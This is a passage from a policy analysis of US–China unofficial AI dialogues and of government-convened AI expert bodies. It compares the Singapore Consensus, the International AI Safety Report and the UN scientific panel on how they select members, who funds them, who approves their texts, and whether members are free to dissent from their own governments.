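The experts also ask states to publish parts of their testing procedures, where national security allows. This is a bigger request of Beijing than of Washington. CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* says that the United States knows very little about how robust the Chinese military's testing is, so Chinese members who supported this practice were asking their armed forces to be more open, though with a broad exception for national security. CNAS's summary does not name the experts, so readers can't tell which Chinese members supported the practice or whether doing so harmed them at home.

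The working group on biology approved its text differently. INHR's experts wrote the recommendations with help from experts at CNAS, and 14 organisations endorsed them, including four Chinese ones, among them Concordia AI and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Members took part as individuals, and INHR notes that the text may not reflect all their views. CNAS did not endorse it, because it never endorses documents as an institution. This arrangement lets an individual stay silent without blocking the text. The Chinese endorsers accepted a suggestion to limit open access to some biological AI models, even though Beijing promotes open-source AI. Like the military practices, though, this is only a proposal for governments to consider.

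### Intelligence collection at the meetings

The anonymous official assumed that every meeting included someone "whose job it is to collect information on us". This did not trouble the official, because the Americans wanted to get information across and a report through Chinese intelligence would reach the leadership faster. Shanahan said he understood why others were cynical about such meetings and that he went in with his eyes open.

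This attitude is sensible for Americans who want to send a message through the informant, as long as they keep secrets to themselves. But if a colleague of the Chinese members is writing a report, they have to assume it will cover what they say too. A Chinese professor who doubts an official position therefore has good reason to keep quiet in the session and raise the doubt over dinner, if at all.

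### Did the dialogues prepare the Biden–Xi agreements?

The claim covers the November 2023 agreement to start official talks on AI and the November 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | Both unofficial series begin |
| October 2022 | The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" on nuclear use |
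| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to start AI talks and to resume military talks |
| Spring 2024 | The Brookings and CISS teams make public their shared view that humans must control nuclear use |
| May 2024 | Official AI talks in Geneva; unofficial meeting in Thailand |
| August 2024 | Brookings and CISS publish their glossary |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear use |

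People who credit track two do so with varying confidence. A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the results of the 2023 summit without such dialogues, because officials first had to become comfortable with the subject. Shanahan goes further, and thinks years of unofficial talks made the 2024 statement possible. Kahl was more careful, and said only that participants in his dialogue had agreed on the principle and that the presidents later endorsed it. Forrest attributed the progress on nuclear weapons to the glossary, which is hard to believe because the glossary had been out for only three months.

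All of them took part in the dialogues or funded them, and none describes an official changing their mind. Sun, a member of the Chinese team, doesn't make the claim. He presents the 2024 consensus as the work of the two presidents and calls track two a "supplementary channel", though he may simply be following the Chinese custom of crediting the leader.

According to CSIS, the US government had already asked the Chinese military for talks on AI before the 2023 agreement, without success. It therefore didn't need track two to give it the idea. If the dialogues contributed to the agreement, they probably did so by making Chinese officials less wary. But the Chinese government had other reasons to become interested in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out.

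The two governments do not appear to have been well prepared for their official meeting in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the talks drifted into political and trade disputes. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, by Keaten and Chan (2024) of the Associated Press, reports that the Americans complained afterwards about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American "restrictions and pressure". Unofficial talks may still have helped bring about the meeting, but five years of them had not given the two sides a common agenda.

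The nuclear statement contained nothing new for Washington either. Kahl was the Pentagon's top policy official when it adopted the principle in 2022. In May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. MacCarthy and Schonander believe that both governments already held the policy for their own reasons and negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. They offer no documents to support their claim, which is easier to confirm for the United States than for China.

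So if track two mattered, it was probably by helping to persuade China to say publicly what the United States had already said. Several groups could claim credit for that. In October 2024, a month before the statement, former American and Asian officials met current and former Chinese officials in Beijing to discuss safeguards against mistaken nuclear use, according to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025).

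Beran's account that the White House used track two to float ideas about military talks shows that the same administration was willing to use the channel. The presidents agreed to resume those talks at the same summit where they agreed to start talks on AI, so at least one result of the summit passed through track two at the White House's initiative. Beran didn't tell KPBS that the White House had done the same for AI or nuclear weapons, and she didn't say which dialogues it used or whether everyone in the room knew where the ideas came from.

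Dated documents would help distinguish the two explanations. If the experts influenced the governments, the idea should appear in the experts' memos before it appears in official files, and officials should have drawn on those memos. If a government was using the channel, the idea should appear in official files first, and notes of meetings like the one at the Pentagon might show officials asking a delegate to raise the subject. Testimony from a Chinese official would be more useful than American recollections, since China's leaders were the ones who had to be persuaded. Both explanations could also be right. Washington could have sent the idea through the dialogue, and Chinese scholars could then have persuaded their own leaders to accept it.

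Proposals that neither government has yet adopted are a better test of independence, because outsiders can follow them from the start. Examples include Sun's suggestion about other strategic weapons and the standards for investigating accidents. Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration is less engaged with these dialogues than earlier administrations were. That makes their work harder, but it also makes their current ideas less likely to have begun in the White House.

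## The US–China digital economy dialogue and the Asia Society's track 1.5 talks

The members of the US–China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy have also made proposals that neither government had adopted. They write about export controls on chips, a topic IDAIS leaves out, and they publish the names of both delegations. In October 2025 they met in Beijing for the eighth time and produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement*. Ten months later, the Asia Society, a New York non-profit, held a track 1.5 dialogue in the same city with a department of the Chinese Communist Party. Most public information about that meeting comes from the department and Chinese state media.

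### The conveners of the digital economy dialogue

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations gets its money from American foundations, companies, members and the State Department. Its rules forbid donors to direct the outcome of a programme. They also forbid money from China, except that a Chinese host may pay for travel, hotels and meals when the Committee takes Americans abroad. The State Department must approve any such money from the Chinese government in advance, unless each side has agreed to cover the local costs of the visitors it hosts. The Committee must tell the travellers about such support, but the 2025 agreement contains no information about who paid for the meeting.

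Since 2022, the Chinese convener has been an investment firm, the China–U.S. Green Fund. Earlier partners included a cybersecurity forum and a strategy institute, according to the National Committee. The fund began in 2015 under the office of the Communist Party's top economic commission, with help from Henry Paulson, a former US Treasury secretary. When Paulson visited, the fund's chairman, Xu Lin, called it China's first and only "state-level" green investment fund, according to the Paulson Institute. An official from the commission's office added that it operated on market terms. Both men may be right, since a fund can choose its investments commercially and still need the goodwill of the body that created it. Its first fund was worth 3.7 billion yuan, or about $550 million, according to ImpactAlpha, so it can afford to pay for a dialogue.

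Xu, who leads the Chinese delegation, spent much of his career at the NDRC, the planning agency that reportedly backs CnAISDA. According to a profile by the business magazine Caixin, he directed work on a national five-year plan and helped negotiate China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Dennis Blair, who leads the American delegation, is a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence who sits on the National Committee's board.

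### How they agree on a text

After each round, the two sides write a consensus agreement, which the conveners send to agencies in both governments. The conveners published the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2024) four months after its meeting, and the 2025 agreement five months after. The delegates can't have finished the 2025 text when they met in Beijing from 28 to 31 October, because it mentions an American levy on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China that President Trump announced only in December. In the months before publication, delegates can correct mistakes, but their superiors can also read a draft and object. The conveners don't publish who saw the drafts.

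Delegates don't sign the agreement individually, as scientists do at IDAIS, so a name on the list proves that someone belonged to the delegation but is weaker evidence that they accepted every sentence. Blair, at least, has publicly answered for the 2023 agreement in an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2024).

The drafters can record a disagreement by attributing a view to one side. For example, they attribute only to "Chinese participants" the view that China's controls on rare earths are a response to American controls on chips. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations also doesn't insist on consensus in every series. Its dialogue on climate finance results in the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Climate Finance and Trade Chairs' Report* (2025), and a chairs' report usually commits the chairs rather than everyone who attended.

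### Counting the delegates

The table sorts the 24 delegates by the first job listed after each name, except for the two leaders. The list describes Xu as head of a green finance association and Blair as a visiting professor, but the table counts both as former officials because the National Committee introduces them elsewhere by their past offices.

| Main affiliation | Chinese delegation | American delegation |
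|---|---|---|
| Government or state body | 0 | 0 |
| State-run university or institute | 9 (two each from Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities, three from other universities, one each from institutes of the national academies of sciences and engineering) | 0 |
| Former official | 1 (Xu) | 1 (Blair) |
| Company or trade association | 5 (two from an electronics chamber of commerce, one from the semiconductor industry association, a silicon executive, a bank director) | 5 (two investors, an insurance executive, a consultant, a technology trade association executive) |
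| Independent think tank or university | 0 | 2 (the National Committee's president, a Stanford scholar) |
| Ownership unclear | 1 (a cybersecurity institute) | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 8 |

So at least ten of the 16 Chinese delegates have a link to the state, compared with at least one of the eight Americans. Both figures are probably too low. Chinese trade associations work under official supervision, and the silicon executive's company has state investors. On the American side, the National Committee takes State Department money, and its president, Stephen Orlins, was a State Department lawyer in the 1970s.

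The listed jobs also leave out earlier careers. Hao Yeli is listed as an adviser to the electronics chamber of commerce, but she is a retired major general. Paul Triolo, listed as a consultant, worked for the US government for more than 25 years. If both were counted as former officials, that row would have two people on each side.

More fundamentally, the count gives equal weight to a dean of microchip engineering and a national security researcher because state universities employ both, although a ministry would care much more about what the researcher said. The count also doesn't show who did the drafting.

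The National Committee describes the participants as evenly divided. That was true of the first meeting in 2019, with ten on each side, but in 2025 there were twice as many Chinese as Americans. The 2025 meeting was in China, so Chinese participants cost less to bring. A larger delegation doesn't get extra votes when both delegations have to agree, but it does have more people who might object to a sentence.

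The most serious gap for AI safety is that neither delegation included anyone who worked for a company that builds frontier models.

### The recommendations on AI and semiconductors

The delegates made six recommendations on AI and four on semiconductors. The last column compares each recommendation with what the two governments wanted in late 2025, and some of these comparisons are matters of judgement.

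| Recommendation | Who would have to act | Closest government position |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on norms for advanced AI, such as no cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure | Both | Neither |
| Support global AI summits and promote safety red lines at the UN and elsewhere | Both | China's |
| Begin bilateral talks on AI safety and security, focused on compatible testing methods | Both | Neither |
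| Research AI models together for healthcare, biotechnology and green technology | Both | China's |
| Set up a high-level dialogue on loss of control between leading laboratories and safety experts | Both | Neither |
| Hold talks on training data and develop data sets together | Both | China's |
| Let markets guide chip investment, avoid excess capacity and respect intellectual property | Both, but mainly China | America's |
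| Replace broad chip restrictions with permits for uses that don't affect national security | Mainly the United States | China's |
| Start joint projects in the United States with Chinese battery and robotics companies | Mainly the United States | China's |
| Restore academic exchanges and ease visas for Chinese scholars | Mainly the United States | China's |

Part of the proposal on cyberattacks restates a voluntary UN norm that both governments accepted in 2015, against damaging critical infrastructure. The new part covers AI data centres and would bind the intelligence services and armed forces of both countries.

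On global governance, the American delegates contradicted their own government. The United States had refused to sign the Paris summit declaration in February 2025, and in September a White House official told the UN Security Council that it rejected centralised international control of AI. China had signed in Paris and wanted the UN to have a larger role. The Trump administration didn't adopt the delegates' view. In August 2026, Brookings still described a widening divide between the two countries at AI summits.

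The proposal for bilateral talks did better, since the two presidents agreed to them in May 2026. The delegates may not have been responsible, because they were asking to revive the Geneva talks and others were too. Their more specific idea was to make each country's tests compatible without requiring a single standard. They also noted that the Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so officials could agree to discuss it but expect to discuss different subjects.

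The delegates' boldest recommendation on AI is the dialogue on loss of control. They wanted it to be "not subject to bilateral pressures", which amounts to asking both governments to keep out, but they didn't explain who would choose the participants or pay for it.

Joint research would have gone beyond the science agreement that the two governments renewed in December 2024, which covers only basic research. The delegates listed biotechnology among the less sensitive fields, although elsewhere in the text they named biological risks as a main concern of American AI security. Developing data sets together would suit China's policy of promoting them, but American rules restrict transfers of sensitive personal data to China.

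The advice to avoid excess capacity is the Chinese delegates' clearest concession, because Beijing rejects Washington's charge that China subsidises more factories than the world needs. But it is a fairly safe one, since the delegates address both countries without accusing either, and China's leaders were themselves campaigning against ruinous price competition at home. Respect for intellectual property is even safer to endorse, since no government opposes it.

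Six of the ten recommendations are closest to China's position and one is closest to America's. The Chinese delegation may have pushed harder or been larger. The American delegation's make-up may also explain the result. Five of its eight members came from companies or trade associations, which often want easier trade with China for their own reasons, and nearly 60 companies and professional firms belong to the National Committee. A convener can refuse Chinese funding and still send a delegation whose interests partly match Beijing's.

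### How the delegates wrote about export controls

Export controls are the hardest subject in the agreement. The delegates made it manageable by pairing American controls on chips with Chinese controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Both sides acknowledged that these controls had harmed both economies. The Americans admitted that the rare earth controls hurt their chip and defence industries, and the Chinese admitted that China could lose market share by retaliating.

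The delegates predicted that restrictions on advanced AI chips "will most likely continue", with exceptions for older ones, but avoided saying whether the American controls were justified. Anyone could accept that prediction without endorsing the controls or demanding their repeal. The delegates also wrote that the controls had at first hindered Chinese AI companies but then spurred them to innovate. The Chinese government likes this argument, and so do American companies that want to sell chips to China.

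In their recommendations, they accepted that national security is a legitimate reason for controls but asked both governments to define it narrowly. They warned against "over-securitization", which echoes Beijing's longstanding complaint that Washington defines security too broadly. They also wanted a joint technical body to clarify the criteria for export licences and a procedure for removing companies from control lists.

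The proposed division into civilian and military goods is the weak point. The same chip can train a medical model or a military one, so a permit would depend on what the buyer did after delivery. The delegates suggested using technology to trace supply chains, which might show where a chip went but not how anyone used it.

An author can be blunter when she doesn't need the other side's consent. In the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group described "multiple rounds of chicken" and a truce that depends on each government's ability to hurt the other. The delegates wrote only that a "tough stance" could be seen as a way to gain leverage.

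### The track 1.5 dialogue of August 2026

The Asia Society's partner is the International Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The department handles relations with foreign political parties and usually has a central role in China's dealings with North Korea (Cai, *Chinese Communist Party's diplomatic arm in 'candid and constructive' meeting*). The two organisations' first meeting in this format was held online in October 2023. About 30 people attended the second dialogue in June 2024 (Zhou, 2024, *Urgent, key issues discussed in Dialogue*), and about 40 attended the third, in Beijing on 25 August 2026.

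The Chinese participants included officials from government departments and local governments as well as scholars. Liu Haixing, head of the International Department, gave the keynote. Liu Jieyi, a former head of China's Taiwan Affairs Office, also took part, according to World Journal's *中美1.5軌對話 中喊：恪守不衝突、不對抗底線* (2026). The Asia Society brought its president Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, and John Thornton, co-chair of its trustees. China Daily's *Dialogue seeks tangible results in Sino-US ties* (2026) names three more speakers: Craig Allen and Sean Stein, the former and current presidents of the US-China Business Council, and Christopher Nixon Cox, a grandson of President Nixon.

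Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) mentions government officials "from both countries", but the only serving officials it identifies are Chinese. The meeting therefore seems to have been track 1.5 for China but track two for the United States. By contrast, the United States Institute of Peace says it took serving Pentagon and State Department officials to track 1.5 talks in Beijing in 2013.

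No joint text or full list of participants has appeared, so the delegate count can't be repeated for this meeting. Lianhe Zaobao's *中美举行1.5轨对话 围绕新时代中美务实合作交流* (2026) summarises a press release from the International Department, in which Thornton and other Americans call for the two countries to follow the presidents' consensus, build political trust and cooperate on trade, healthcare, AI and food security. *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, gives nearly the same list but attributes it to "both sides" and to "representatives" in general, rather than to the department's American guests.

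The day before, the American delegates had met Wang Huning, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top leadership. Xinhua's *Wang Huning meets US delegates attending third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue* (2026) reports that "the US side" agreed to act on the consensus about "strategic stability" and to guard against risks such as those from AI. Readers could mistake this for a statement by the American government. The delegates may well have said it, and it would have been consistent with Washington's position, because Trump had agreed to the phrase in May. But the account comes entirely from their hosts. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also met Thornton and Rudd that day, but its account, *Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with Co-Chair of Board of Trustees* (2026), lists only who met and the general subject.

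Because officials took part in the Asia Society talks, an American with a warning about AI could deliver it to one of China's leaders in person. The digital economy delegates don't appear to have had that access. But a Party department chose the agenda with the Asia Society, supplied the main speaker and reported the result. A Chinese scholar who doubted official policy would have had to say so in front of officials.

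The published reports also covered AI in much less detail than the digital economy agreement did. Participants explored cooperation on AI, but the reports contain nothing as specific as compatible tests or a ban on attacking data centres. The most concrete remark came from Cox, who told China Daily that the two countries could agree on preventing AI from harming children. Participants may have discussed AI in more detail in private.

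It would be unfair to judge the meeting only by its lack of independence, because the dialogue has two other purposes that officials help with. Zhang Tengjun, of a Chinese foreign policy institute, told Zhou in 2024 that it lets policymakers "convey authoritative information" in an unofficial setting. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University told Global Times that it also carries assessments and proposals to decision-makers. The August meeting took place a month before Xi's visit to Washington. Liu also addressed the "political dialogue" in Beijing that November, and state media again reported "candid, in-depth and constructive" views, according to A News.

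The American convener can limit its partner's control over the record by publishing its own account. After a meeting in New York in January 2024, the Asia Society (2024) published two short paragraphs naming the Chinese delegation's leader and listing the subjects discussed. The only view it attributed to either side was a wish to keep talking.

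## Expert groups set up by governments: Singapore, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

In the Asia Society's talks, the Chinese hosts did most of the reporting. Other governments have convened AI experts under rules that leave most of the writing to the experts. Singapore convened the scientists behind the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what harm it might cause. In 2025, the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI.

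Governments created these groups, serving officials have formal roles in them, and the members assess research instead of discussing a dispute between their countries, so none of them is a track-two dialogue in the strict sense. But their organisers also need independent work from people with links to states, often the same people who attend the dialogues. The organisers have also published some of their procedures, so outsiders can sometimes see who can overrule whom.

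The table covers the first three tests of independence.

| Body | Who selects the participants | Who pays | Who approves the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | Unclear | Singapore's government hosts the conference; other funding is unclear | A small committee and its writers, after comments from participants |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate an advisory panel | Britain commissioned it and provides the secretariat | The chair |
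| UN panel | The UN Secretary-General proposes members; the General Assembly appoints them | UN bodies provide the secretariat; other funding is unclear | Apparently the members |

### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the first conference, on 26 April 2025. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan it, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit in February had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". He praised Singapore's government for showing otherwise. Organisers who want to show agreement have a reason to leave out anything contentious.

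A planning committee of eight academics wrote the first draft. Its members included Xue Lan and three of the founders of IDAIS: Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang. Everyone at the conference could comment, in writing or in person, and the writers revised the text several times. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) present the result as points of "broad consensus" in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They don't explain who chose the guests, how the writers dealt with conflicting comments, or whether every participant accepted the final version. The paper lists participants as contributors in their individual capacities, which is a weaker commitment than a signature.

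Two of the five writing coordinators worked for Singapore's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Ong Chen Hui, an IMDA official, had signed the IDAIS statement in Venice. No public evidence shows that the two coordinators steered the text, but they were well placed to do so. Singapore probably cared more about getting an agreement than about its details. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, argued in February 2026 that small states can't dictate the rules for AI systems from elsewhere but can turn science into policy, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

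The 2025 Singapore Consensus leaves out research on AI policy, so its contributors didn't have to decide whether governments should license powerful models or whether Washington should restrict chip exports. It also highlights "areas of mutual interest", meaning safety work that competitors can share without giving up much advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do with information on aviation safety. A professor at a state university can call for better ways to evaluate AI systems without offending any government, so the document provides almost no evidence on the fourth test, whether members can contradict their own governments.

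The second edition followed a conference in May 2026 and is closer to politics. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) still excludes policy research, but some of the technical work it recommends would be of little use unless governments acted on it. For example, it recommends research on hardware that would let companies, or even states, prove that they were keeping their commitments, and on ways for outside authorities to learn about powerful systems that companies use only internally.

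The contributors include employees of Alibaba, Huawei and Ant Group and two people from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. They warn that developers are close to releasing open-weight models that could help with biological attacks and that lack effective safeguards. Because Beijing promotes open models, the warning is a sign of independence, but a weak one, since they propose more research as the remedy. A month earlier in London, Yao and Zhang had gone further and asked developers to delay releases that tests showed to be dangerous.

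Five of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee came from Chinese organisations, up from two of the eight planners in 2025. One was Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, whose name is not on the Shanghai IDAIS statement. He may find a research agenda safer to endorse than a demand for regulation. IMDA also gained a seat on the committee and ran the secretariat with Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter.

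### Who has the last word in the International AI Safety Report

At the British AI safety summit in November 2023, 30 countries agreed to support a shared scientific report, and Britain asked Bengio to chair it. The drafting rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. He also appoints senior advisers, who have included Yao, Zhang and Russell.

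Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating country nominates one member, as do the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Panel members comment on drafts, and the chair tries to bring them to a consensus. If they can't agree, he decides, and a member who still disagrees can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. The secretariat, based mainly in Britain's AI Security Institute, advises the chair on whom to recruit, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits.

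Many panel members are officials. In July 2025, the American nominee was a lawyer at the Commerce Department and the British nominee was a ministry's chief scientific adviser, according to the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. China had nominated Zeng Yi. Members were also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, which is unusual for reviewers.

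At least one member, the Irish nominee Ciarán Seoighe, used the right to dissent. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024, includes his objections to its tone and its lack of rights assessments. His objections did not stop the report, whereas objections within ASEAN-ISIS had stopped that group's statement on Cambodia.

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK government's web page on the first full edition, claims that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This is too strong, because government nominees commented on the drafts and the writers took up comments where they saw fit. The rules do rule out a government veto. In his foreword to *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) wrote more carefully that it was important to him that the British government had agreed to the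 scientists' "complete independence". A government that grants independence can also withdraw it, though doing so in the middle of a report would be embarrassing.

The first full edition, in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), left these out to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. Bengio says that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including the UN panel, could cover the rest. Politics might also have played a part. In February 2025, the British institute that hosts the secretariat replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and said it would not focus on bias, a subject the Trump administration also disliked. But there is no evidence that either government asked Bengio to narrow the report.

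The United States then withdrew its support. In November 2025, an update in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still listed 30 countries on the panel. The second edition, published in February 2026, listed 29, without the United States. Bengio said that the Americans had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether they disliked the content or were pulling out of international projects in general. The report lost an important endorsement but was not delayed, because the chair did not need their consent.

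On the first test, the report does well as far as governments are concerned but depends heavily on one man's choices. The 2026 edition had more than 30 writers, of whom only Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI came from a Chinese organisation, and none came from a Chinese university or state laboratory. Beijing therefore had little leverage over the writers through their employers, but readers also learn little from it about what scientists in China think. On the fourth test, the report makes no policy recommendations, so its writers can describe a danger without having to oppose their governments' policies on it.

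### The UN panel and the fight over its members

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for its 40 seats. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed 40 names, and the Assembly appointed all of them in February 2026 for three years. Guterres emphasised in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that they serve in a personal capacity. China and the United States have two members each, and Russia has one, according to IISD, a research institute based in Canada.

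Governments usually approve such appointments without a vote. The United States insisted on one and argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The appointments were approved by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, regretted that a vote had been held, United Nations records show.

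Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions, according to the news aggregator Particle's *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. The Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine couldn't oppose one person without withholding support from the other 39. Voting on a single list makes it harder to keep out someone who answers to a state, but also harder for a government to remove a scientist it dislikes. The two American members, for example, sit on the panel even though their own government voted against it, which would be difficult if Washington had the right to nominate them.

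Rules on conflicts of interest matter because some members work for companies with a lot at stake. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists a research leader at Google DeepMind and the head of a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. These jobs are already public, so disclosure alone would add little. It would be more useful to know whether members must stand aside when colleagues write about their companies. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the panel, and their founding resolution doesn't explain how the panel should set its rules of procedure. In the UN panels on climate and biodiversity, all member states meet to decide such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

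The Tech Policy Press article *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* objects that neither the panel's first report nor its organising documents address independence from companies or states. It adds that politicians control the panel's calendar, because the panel has to publish in time for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments did show some concern about who would work closely with the experts when they declined to give the secretariat to the UN's digital office and spread the work across several UN agencies.

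The panel's preliminary report informed the first session of that dialogue, in Geneva in the summer of 2026. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, led the work on the report, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute Bengio founded. He therefore had a leading role in all three bodies, and the Singapore Consensus also takes much of its material from the International AI Safety Report. Any agreement among the three would therefore be weaker confirmation than agreement among three separate groups. It is too early to apply the fourth test to the panel's members beyond the two Americans.

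### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that has assessed climate science since 1988. The UK government described IPCC practice as an inspiration for the International AI Safety Report, but the AI report didn't adopt the IPCC's best-known procedure, in which governments approve the most widely read part of each IPCC report.

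IPCC scientists write a long report and a short Summary for Policymakers. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) describes three rounds of review, first by experts, then by experts and governments, and finally by governments. Delegates then go through the summary line by line with the authors in the room, and every sentence needs consensus.

Governments only "accept" the long report, without discussing each line. But authors may change it after acceptance to make it consistent with the summary, provided they list the changes in writing (IPCC, 2024). Wording that diplomats negotiated for the summary can therefore affect the scientists' chapters.

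In March 2023, delegates met in Switzerland to approve the summary of a synthesis of earlier IPCC reports. Much of the draft came word for word from those reports, but the delegates still argued over which findings to include. They finished more than 48 hours late, according to *Contentious issues during IPCC's Synthesis Report approval* (Bose and Bomzan, 2023). EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* concludes that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the message.

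Governments also add material to the IPCC's summaries for policymakers. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with final versions and found that recent summaries grew by 17 to 53 per cent during review and approval. Some additions may have made the science clearer, so the increase in length doesn't measure political interference.

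Governments in the IPCC sometimes can't agree. In 1990, they did not approve a synthesis prepared by the panel's chair, Bert Bolin, and the panel had to assemble one largely from text it already had, according to *Politics of Approval*. In late 2025, they were deadlocked over when the next reports should appear. Some wanted them ready for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris climate agreement, while others wanted more time to study them, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

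In return, the IPCC gets what De Pryck (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, calls governments' "ownership" of the content. A delegation that has accepted a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists. Bengio's writers can't hold governments to their text in this way, and the United States could walk away from the report with little consequence. But they can publish much faster. The second full edition came about a year after the first, with updates in between, whereas an IPCC cycle takes five to seven years. Five-year-old findings about AI would be useless to most policymakers.

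Giving governments ownership of a report also does not guarantee that they will stay involved. American delegates had approved IPCC summaries for decades, but in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise for the UN panel. An advisory council could amend the report, but each amendment would need a two-thirds majority, and the text could include notes of dissent. No single country could block a sentence, as one can at the IPCC, but a bloc with enough votes could still rewrite one, which Bengio's rules don't allow.

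The IPCC's procedure makes independence easier to judge because governments press for changes openly. Their delegates speak in an official capacity, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports on the sessions, and anyone can compare the approved summary with the longer report it summarises. When a chair controls the text, no delegate has to ask for a change in public. If an employer or a ministry has quietly told an author to leave something out, readers have no earlier version to check.

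## Which designs protect independent views

The table compares the cases on the four tests. The last column covers only public signs that members contradicted their own governments, so it may understate how willing members of private dialogues were to do so.

| Case | Who selects the participants | Who pays | Who approves the text | Signs of members contradicting their own government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
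| CSCAP | National committees, some close to ministries | Varies by committee | All the committees | Little |
| ASEAN-ISIS | Member institutes, some of them state agencies | Governments, in part | All the institutes | Little |
| IDAIS | Private organisers and local hosts | Private foundations, at least recently | The participants | Some, even from Chinese members |
| Brookings and Tsinghua | Apparently a convener on each side | Private donors, in part | Both teams | Clear from Americans, mild from Chinese members |
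| INHR and CNAS | Unclear for the Chinese side | Private donors, in part | Unnamed experts | Hidden |
| Company meetings in Geneva | Unclear | Unclear | No text | Hidden |
| Digital economy dialogue | A convener on each side | Unclear | Both delegations | Clear from Americans, slight from Chinese members |
| Asia Society track 1.5 | The Asia Society and a Party department | Unclear | No joint text | None in public |
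| Singapore Consensus | Unclear | Singapore, in part | A small committee and its writers | Very little |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair | Britain, at least in part | The chair | Little, since it makes no recommendations |
| UN panel | The Secretary-General and the General Assembly | UN bodies, in part | Apparently the members | Too early to say |

Some of the clearest signs of dissent come from IDAIS and the digital economy dialogue, partly because both publish a text and a list of names that outsiders can check.

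IDAIS also combines private funding with personal invitations, and its Chinese members have gone further than those of any other dialogue in the table. The design may not be the only reason, since many of these members are eminent scientists and Chinese leaders had already expressed concern about AI safety. The eleven cases are too few and differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one rule.

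Comparing participants within a single dialogue is cleaner because they work under the same rules. In both the digital economy dialogue and Brookings' talks with Tsinghua, the Americans departed further from their government's positions than the Chinese did from theirs. A convener can't change what happens to participants when they go home, but it can make speaking less risky or make it easier for readers to see where someone held back.

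### Advice for organisers of AI dialogues

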